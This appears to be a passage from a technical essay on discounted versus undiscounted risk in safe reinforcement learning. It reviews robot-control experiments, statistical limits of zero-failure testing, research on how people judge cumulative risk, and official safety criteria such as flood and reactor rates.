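This is good evidence that the method works on these tasks, but we can learn little from it about γ_h. Li and colleagues report neither the value they used nor results for other values, and they don't compare the critic's predictions with how often the robot stayed safe. Their method also differs from the Lagrangian one in several ways at once, including the backup policy. A running robot can probably slow down within a few steps, so even a critic that accounts for only the near future might be good enough here.

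It is unclear whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. Discounting makes this kind of safety value too high, but taking the lower of two estimates reduces it. Only a comparison with observed failures could show which effect is larger.

Ju and colleagues varied how far ahead a critic looks, using a fixed window instead of a discount factor. They trained a four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random pushes or noise in its actions. The robot completed more episodes with their method than with either an ordinary learned controller or the same controller plus a safety filter that looks one step ahead.

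The 50-step window tended to do worse than the 25-step one, even though, mathematically, a longer window can only help the critic predict late failures. These windows roughly match the effective horizons for γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.96. Critics with long windows were harder to train and were too cautious under unfamiliar conditions. The filter then intervened so often that returns fell, and sometimes the robot completed fewer episodes.

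Pan and colleagues had similar trouble with the discount factor itself. They trained their own method with γ = 0.999 but used 0.99 for the competing methods, which performed significantly worse at 0.999. They give no figures for this comparison, and it doesn't isolate the effect on risk because the factor applied to reward as well as cost. Still, the comparison suggests that a designer can't raise γ until the bias is negligible and expect the algorithm to keep working.

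### Estimated and true probabilities

Pan and colleagues also made the most direct measurement of the bias, using FrozenLake, a small task in which an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. They compared the true probability of success with the learned discounted probability of safe arrival, before and after dividing it by the compensation factor φ, the average weight of a success. The uncorrected estimates were much too low, and the corrected ones were considerably closer to the truth.

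The task is small enough to calculate the size of the effect exactly. On the standard 4 × 4 map, the agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and sideways otherwise. The best policy reaches the goal with probability 14/17, or about 82%. This policy has the following values at the starting cell.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted probability of safe arrival | 0.54 | 0.78 |
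| Average weight of a success, φ | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Discounted probability divided by φ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| True probability | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Since the correction is exact for exact values, any error left in the FrozenLake experiment must come from learning the two quantities imperfectly.

But the main algorithm learns the value W instead of this estimate. W counts a fall into a hole as −1 rather than 0. On the same map with γ = 0.999, W is 0.62 at the starting cell, and dividing by φ raises it only to 0.65, far below 0.82. Pan and colleagues don't compare the corrected W with true probabilities, so their calibration result doesn't apply to the algorithm they recommend.

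They preferred W for a practical reason. They trained agents with each quantity for the same number of iterations, using the compensation factor in both cases, and measured how often the agents reached the target safely.

| Task | Trained with the discounted arrival probability | Trained with W |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, with noisy actions | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper, with noisy actions | 32% | 94% |
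| PointGoal | 45% | 78% |
| FixedWing | 47% | 88% |

Training on the quantity for which φ is an exact correction produced much worse policies, because that quantity gives the agent little to learn from. A number that is good for training may therefore be a poor estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and a designer may need one estimate for training and another for the probability.

The experiments also don't show that the corrected estimate can hold a policy to a chosen probability. Pan and colleagues required a success probability of at least 0.5, but their agents succeeded in 78% to 94% of runs. On the Hopper task, every requirement from 0.1 to 0.7 led to a high success rate, so in that range the requirement acts more like a tuning parameter than a limit. They explain that their updates lower the cost and improve the chance of arrival together, so the policy usually ends up well above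 the requirement. A better test would be a harder task in which the lowest-cost acceptable policy only just meets the requirement.

### Discounted training, undiscounted tables

All of these recent experiments discount or otherwise down-weight later events in training, then report undiscounted results. Li and colleagues count unsafe steps per episode, Pan and colleagues report the share of runs that reach the target, and Ju and colleagues report the share of successful episodes. Undiscounted results are the right choice for a reader who wants to know how often an agent fails. But the reader can't tell from them alone whether an agent met the limit it trained under, because the limit and the results are in different units.

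Whether costs are discounted can affect a comparison between methods. Pan and colleagues limited the expected discounted cost of several competing methods to the average minimum cumulative cost of their own method. Their cost tables appear to add up costs without discounting. If the limit came from the same kind of sum, it was looser than an undiscounted limit of the same size. For example, a cost of 1 per step over 200 steps adds up to 200, but the discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is about 87. A discounted limit of 200 would have no effect, because the discounted sum of such costs can never exceed 100.

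The same methods also set a limit of 0 on discounted failures. Discounting doesn't change which policies meet that limit, but it still affects training. An agent that can't quite reach 0 has to trade failures against reward, and a late failure counts less than an early one.

The average number of unsafe steps per episode also doesn't show how many episodes contain a violation. An average of one could mean one unsafe step in every episode, or 100 in one episode out of 100. Li and colleagues use a critic that estimates the probability of any violation before the horizon, so the share of episodes with at least one violation would be closer to what it predicts.

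A reader can't recover the rate of actual collisions from the figures that Pan and colleagues report, because their "unsafe" category seems to include runs that merely failed to reach the target. They give average costs for safe runs, unsafe runs and all runs. For their method on PointGoal these are 58.23, 74.07 and 61.53, which implies that 21% of runs were unsafe. Almost exactly the same share failed to reach the target. For a competing method called Sauté, the same calculation gives 61%, although Pan and colleagues say that it often stays in safe regions without finishing the task.

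### What zero failures can show

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger set of tests, with ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes for each trained policy. In one task, a vehicle is given a winding path that leaves its lane. In the other, a quadrotor is given a vertical loop that goes above a ceiling. The reward favours following the path exactly, so the agent has to give up some reward to stay safe.

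| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Safe episodes, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 47.3% |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian limit on expected cost | 30.0% | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Learned backup policy with safety check | 100% | 100% |

Constrained policy optimization is another standard method that limits expected cost. Its results and those of the Lagrangian method show how unsafe a policy can be after training under such a limit. They don't show that discounting is the cause, because the experiment doesn't vary the discount factor and a failure to learn could have the same effect. The results for the two penalties support Geibel and Wysotzki's complaint that a designer can't tell the probability of failure from the size of a penalty.

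Two of these methods had no failures in the vehicle task. For the backup policy, the main evidence of safety is a proof, and the tests only check that its assumptions hold in the simulator. The high penalty comes with no proof, so everything depends on the test episodes. If a policy fails in each independent episode with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

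$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. A vehicle episode follows a 20-second path, and a 0.3% risk every 20 seconds gives a 42% chance of failure within an hour. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million at the same confidence level, a tester would need about 3 million episodes without a failure.

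Pooling all ten training runs gives 10,000 episodes and lowers the bound to 0.03%, but only for the average over those ten policies. A new training run may produce a worse policy. For the Lagrangian method in the vehicle task, the 95% confidence interval for the typical share of safe episodes per run was 0% to 67%. If ten out of ten trained policies pass a test, up to 26% of future training runs could produce one that fails it, by the same formula with n = 10.

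The bound is similar when we count steps. If a policy with a constant hazard survives 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, we can rule out only hazards above about 3 in a million per step. At that hazard, the policy has a 95% chance of failing within the next million steps.

Even this conclusion may be too optimistic if the hazard isn't constant. If a part always wears out at step 1,500 and the simulator starts each episode with a new part, no number of 1,000-step episodes will reveal the failure. Short episodes also hide the effect of discounting, because an agent that ignores late failures looks safe when the test ends before they happen.

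### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies only the discount factor for risk and measures how often the resulting policies fail. Such a test would need episodes much longer than the effective horizon and a choice between early and late risks. For each policy, the experimenter would record the critic's predicted discounted risk, the average of γ^τ over test runs, and the share of runs that fail within a stated number of steps. The first two numbers differ by the learning error, and the last two by the effect of discounting.

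The robot on the slope would be a suitable first test case. If the theory is right, an agent trained to minimise discounted risk should wait for the crew when γ = 0.95 and walk off at once when γ = 0.99. The predicted failure rates are 26% and 5% respectively, so about 100 test runs of each policy would usually be enough to tell them apart.

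## How people judge risk over time and how institutions state it

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar defend discounting on the grounds that people are less troubled by a possible bug in the distant future than by one today. The main objection to discounted risk also depends on how people think. A reported risk of 5% for a machine that is certain to wreck itself misleads readers only if they take it to mean a 5% chance. Psychologists have tested how well people add up risks over time, and economists have asked the public how much future deaths matter.

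### Judging many small risks together

In the 1970s, most people knew that seat belts prevented injuries, but few drivers wore them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggest that drivers think about one trip at a time. They estimate that about 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury, which may be too rare to worry anyone. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the probability of at least one disabling injury is

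$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000}\approx 0.33.$$

This is the formula for the machine with a constant hazard, applied to trips instead of steps. The same calculation gives about a 1% probability of death. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, the discounted risk of injury would be 0.1%, which is about the driver's risk over the next 100 trips, or six to seven weeks of driving.

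The size of the reported number matters because people tend to ignore small probabilities. Slovic and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Every hazard had the same expected loss of $495, and every policy cost $500. When a hazard had a 25% chance of causing a $1,980 loss, 73% of players insured against it. When a hazard had a 0.2% chance of causing a $247,500 loss, which would have made them lose the farm, only 33% did. Discounting can make a large risk look small enough to ignore. For the robot that waits 300 steps on the slope, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the reported chance of destruction from 26% to 0.9%.

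Slovic and colleagues tested whether lifetime figures would change drivers' minds. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. One group read the probabilities of death and injury for a single trip, and the other read them for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of 41 people (10%) expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

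The experiment can't show how much of this difference came from the longer period, because the groups also read different advice. The single-trip group read that wearing seat belts was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was quite important. The experiment also measured intentions, which Slovic and colleagues caution may not last or lead people to wear seat belts.

### Can people work out the total themselves?

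Drivers who see only the risk per trip have to combine many small probabilities, which most people do badly. In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) tested 40 students at Uppsala University. Twenty of them judged a whisky production line with four steps, each with an independent chance of error. Ten of these students saw each step's chance of error and estimated the probability of at least one error in the product. The other ten saw each step's chance of success and estimated the probability of no error.

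Suppose the chances of error are 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The probability of at least one error is

$$1-0.7\times0.8\times0.9\times0.95\approx0.52.$$

Adding the four chances gives 65%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 16%, which is far too low. Before feedback, most students underestimated the chance of at least one error and overestimated the chance of none, as they would if they were averaging. After 60 practice problems with the correct answers, the typical error across the whole experiment fell from 23 percentage points to 9. Many students still seemed to be adding rather than multiplying, but had learned to report somewhat less than the sum.

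Averaging is more misleading over longer periods, because the average doesn't grow with the number of steps. For the machine at full speed, averaging gives a 0.1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps, when the actual chance is 63%. Adding the risks of each step gives 100%, which is too high, but the owner would still know that failure is likely.

The other 20 students solved problems with the same numbers but a different story, in which they estimated how much of a substance was in a patient's blood from the proportions of cells that carried four viruses. Nothing in this version was random or dangerous, yet the students began with the same bias. A relaxed attitude to risk therefore can't explain the underestimates. Neither can a view that later harm matters less, because neither version involved a delay.

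Juslin and colleagues also review experiments that did ask about risk over time. In one, by Doyle, many participants added up the yearly risks. Some gave the average, or started from one year's risk and adjusted it upwards. Almost nobody used the correct formula.

In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues surveyed people online about the risk of at least one flood over a long period. One group severely underestimated the risk, and another moderately overestimated it. The first group may have stayed close to the annual figure, and the second may have added up the yearly chances. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, the probability of at least one in 30 years is 26%. Staying close to the annual figure gives something near 1%, and adding up the yearly chances gives 30%.

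De La Maza and colleagues also asked participants to make flood insurance choices, and randomized whether these came before or after the risk estimates. Those who underestimated the total risk made riskier choices. When people received the total for a relevant period, both their estimates and their choices improved. De La Maza and colleagues conclude that people given only annual figures may be exposed to harm they would not accept if fully informed.

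### What happens when people see the total

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, used real money to test the effect of showing people the cumulative risk. In their first experiment, participants started each round with $95 and could pay 45 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $45. Some participants saw this 1% chance, and others saw only the 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. About one participant in 100, selected by a public lottery, was paid based on their choices.

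Three further experiments framed the same decision as a choice about flood insurance. The last column below shows how much the longer-term figure raised the share of participants who chose protection in the first round.

| Experiment | Participants in the comparison | Chose protection after seeing 1% | Increase after seeing 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58.4% | 11.7 points |
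| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, with earnings carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 55.5% | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, with people from flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72.0% | 5.7 points |

Participants made the decision 15 times and learned after each round whether a loss had occurred. The effect generally persisted despite this experience, except among people from flood-prone areas, for whom it disappeared in the round immediately after a flood.

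The result shows that stating the risk over a longer period changes people's choices, but not that it improves them. Each premium covered one round, in which the chance of a loss was 1%, and equalled the expected loss. A risk-averse person should buy the insurance and a risk-seeking person should refuse it, however the risk is described. Anyone whose choice depends on the description either failed to work out the total from the 1% or mistook the 26% for the chance of a loss in the next round.

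Later experiments in the series suggest that people pay too little attention to the period. When Chaudhry and colleagues described the same flood risk as a 5% chance over 5 years or an 87% chance over 200 years, both descriptions increased insurance purchases by similar amounts. In another experiment, they told some people that the chance of a flood was 63% over 10 years and others that it was 63% over 200 years. The risk per year is about 19 times as high over the shorter period. Compared with a stated chance of 1%, the 63% figure raised purchases by 21 percentage points for the 200-year period and by about twice as much for the 10-year period.

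So people do adjust for the period, but not nearly enough. This should worry a designer who wants to report a discounted risk together with its discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the reader would have to understand that the figure refers to a random period averaging 100 steps, and many people have trouble even with a fixed period stated in years.

### An error in arithmetic or a view about time?

Someone who thinks the chance of a flood in the next 30 years is 1%, when it is 26%, has made a mistake. It isn't a mistake to know the chance is 26% and still worry less about a flood in year 30 than about one next year. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to state the total probability and vary when the harm occurs. Chaudhry and colleagues came closest when they stated a 63% chance over either 10 or 200 years. People responded less to the 200-year figure, but this doesn't show that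 they care less about later floods, because the longer period also meant a lower risk in each year and the insurance covered only one year. The other experiments compare people's estimates with the correct total, or compare choices after describing the same constant risk over different periods.

A person's mistaken estimate of a risk can equal the discounted risk. For example, a driver might put the lifetime chance of injury at 0.1%, which is also the result of applying a discount factor of 0.99 per trip. If the driver accepts a correction to 33%, they were trying to estimate the undiscounted probability. If they reply that an injury in 40 years is hardly worth thinking about, they are expressing a preference about time.

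The experiments show that people often get the total risk wrong when they see only the risk per trip or per year, which is a reason to calculate the total for them. The experiments use a formula from probability theory to mark the answers, so they can't also establish that the formula is correct. It would still give 33% if every participant had put the lifetime chance of injury at 1 in 100,000.

### How much do later deaths matter?

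Surveys by economists come closer to testing whether people care less about later harm. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed more than 3,000 households in Maryland, the Washington area and the United States as a whole. In a typical question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acts. The government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one that saves the 100 people now and one that saves the 200 people later. A second question changed the numbers or the dates to find out how many later lives a respondent considered equal to one life today.

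| Delay | Later lives that the median respondent considered equal to one life now | Implied discount factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 25 years | 6 | 0.93 |
| 100 years | 45 | 0.96 |

The last column gives the value of γ for which γ^t matches each answer. No single value fits all three. If people discounted at the five-year rate throughout, they would need 2.3^5, or about 64, lives in 25 years to make up for one life today, but the median answer was 6. Different samples answered the five-year question and the longer-term ones, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a designer taking γ from public opinion would need to know which delay to ask about.

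Given a choice between a programme that would save 100 lives today and one that would save 4,000 lives in 25 years, 38% of respondents chose the first. About 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people, and some of them mentioned a responsibility to future generations.

All of this concerns how bad people judge a harm to be, not how likely they think it is. The question states how many people will die and when, so a respondent who considers six deaths 25 years from now as bad as one today still accepts that six people will die.

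However, some respondents were thinking about probability. Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives now for their reasons, and the table lists the most common identifiable ones.

| Reason | Delays of 5 and 10 years | Delays of 25 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress will make it possible to save people later | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| One should live day by day | 21.2% | 31.7% |
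| The future is uncertain | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Solve the problem now | 9.7% | – |
| The life saved may be the respondent's own or a relative's | 7.3% | 6.5% |

A person who expects technology to save the later victims doubts that they will die if the government does nothing. That belief belongs in the estimate of how many deaths will occur, where others can check it. The same may be true of uncertainty about the future. Technology and uncertainty together account for a third of the explanations at the shorter delays and almost half at the longer ones. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that people who mentioned technology may not have answered the intended question.

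The wording of the question has a large effect too. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, gave several versions to a total of 401 respondents. The apparent preference for present lives varied greatly between versions, depending partly on whether the question brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind. In many versions, respondents showed no preference for current generations over future ones. The large discounts that Cropper and colleagues found are therefore not a stable measure of how much people value later lives.

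Frederick's *Valuing future life and future lives* (2006) separates two reasons for giving a later outcome less weight. The outcome may do less good or harm when it arrives, or a person may give less weight to an equal good or harm because it comes later. Suppose an owner plans to use a machine for 1,000 steps and then scrap it. The owner loses 100 steps of use if the machine is wrecked at step 900, and 900 if it is wrecked at step 100. The later wreck is a smaller loss even for an owner who doesn't discount at all. A designer can assign different losses to the two wrecks without changing the probability of either. Frederick also distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting other people's, which needs a separate justification.

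### The question nobody seems to have asked

There appears to be no published experiment on whether people accept discounted risk as a measure of risk. A simple one could use the robot on the slope. Participants would learn that walking off at once has a 5% chance of destroying the robot, while waiting has a 26% chance, spread evenly over 300 steps. They would then say which plan is riskier, which they would choose, and whether the risk of waiting is better described as 26% or as 1.9%, which is the discounted risk with γ = 0.95.

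The questions should be separate because people could answer them differently. Someone might call waiting riskier and choose it anyway, because a later loss seems less bad. This person discounts the harm but uses "risk" to mean its probability. Someone who calls waiting safer after seeing both probabilities would be using the word in a way closer to discounted risk. Without such an experiment, neither side knows what most people would say. A clear result would help designers choose words that the public understands, but 1.9% would still not be the chance that the robot is destroyed.

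### Rates that a reader can convert

Official safety criteria usually state the probability of an event per unit of exposure, such as a year at one address, a year of operation for one reactor, or an hour of flight.

- Flood maps in the United States use the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year.
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats severely.
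- American and European aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

A reader who knows the lifetime exposure can convert each of these figures to a lifetime risk with the formula used for car trips, if the hazard is constant and the units of exposure are independent. The exposures in this table are examples.

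| Stated rate | Exposure | Probability of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, 1% per year | 10 years | 9.6% |
| Flood, 1% per year | 30 years | 26% |
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 reactor for 40 years | 0.4% |
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 100 reactors for 40 years each | 33% |
| One airliner failure condition, 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1 aircraft for 60,000 hours | 0.006% |
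| One airliner failure condition, 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1,000 aircraft for 60,000 hours each | 5.8% |

The nuclear and aviation figures are calculated as if every reactor or aircraft were exactly at the benchmark, and are not forecasts. The aviation figure applies to each failure condition separately. An airliner with 100 such conditions, all at the benchmark, would have a total catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, or a 0.6% chance of such a failure over 60,000 hours.

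The same rate can look negligible to one person and serious to another because they are responsible for different amounts of exposure. The operator of one reactor faces a 0.4% chance of core damage over 40 years, while a regulator responsible for 100 reactors faces a 33% chance. In a similar disagreement over seat belts, a driver thinks about one trip and a safety official thinks about millions. Slovic and colleagues suggest that each has some justification for thinking the other is wrong. Both can calculate the total risk that concerns them from the same rate.

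The conversion assumes that the annual rate is constant and known, and that events are independent. If a river becomes more dangerous each year, the 1% figure for this year is too low for later years, and the reader needs a separate rate for each. If the annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, its average is 1%, but the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 23%, compared with 26% if the annual chance is known to be 1%. Reactors of the same design may share a fault, so their accidents may not be independent.

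A rate also does not limit lifetime risk, which keeps growing with exposure. In this respect, the official criteria resemble a risk limit that resets every period. An institution that wants at most a 5% chance of an accident across all its reactors still has to calculate what rate that allows.

Under the same assumption of constant hazard, a reader can recover the rate h from a discounted risk. If D is the discounted risk, rearranging the earlier formula gives

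$$h=\frac{D(1-\gamma)}{\gamma(1-D)}.$$

Suppose an analyst discounts by 5% a year (γ = 0.95) and reports a discounted flood risk of 0.16 over unlimited time. A reader who knows γ and is sure that the hazard is constant can use the formula to find the annual chance of flooding, 1%, and then the chance within 30 years, 26%. But a house with a 17% chance of flooding next year and no chance afterwards also has a discounted risk of 0.16, and its chance of flooding within 30 years is only 17%. Telling the two houses apart would require more information, such as a list of yearly rates.

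These official criteria show that some institutions use the word "risk" for a probability that hasn't been discounted. Three examples don't rule out that other institutions discount it, and regulators' usage doesn't make a definition correct. Whatever the custom, a rate is useful because people can apply it to different periods. A family that plans to stay in a house for 10 years can use a 1% annual chance of a flood to calculate a 9.6% chance of at least one flood in that time, and a bank can use the same rate to calculate a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage.
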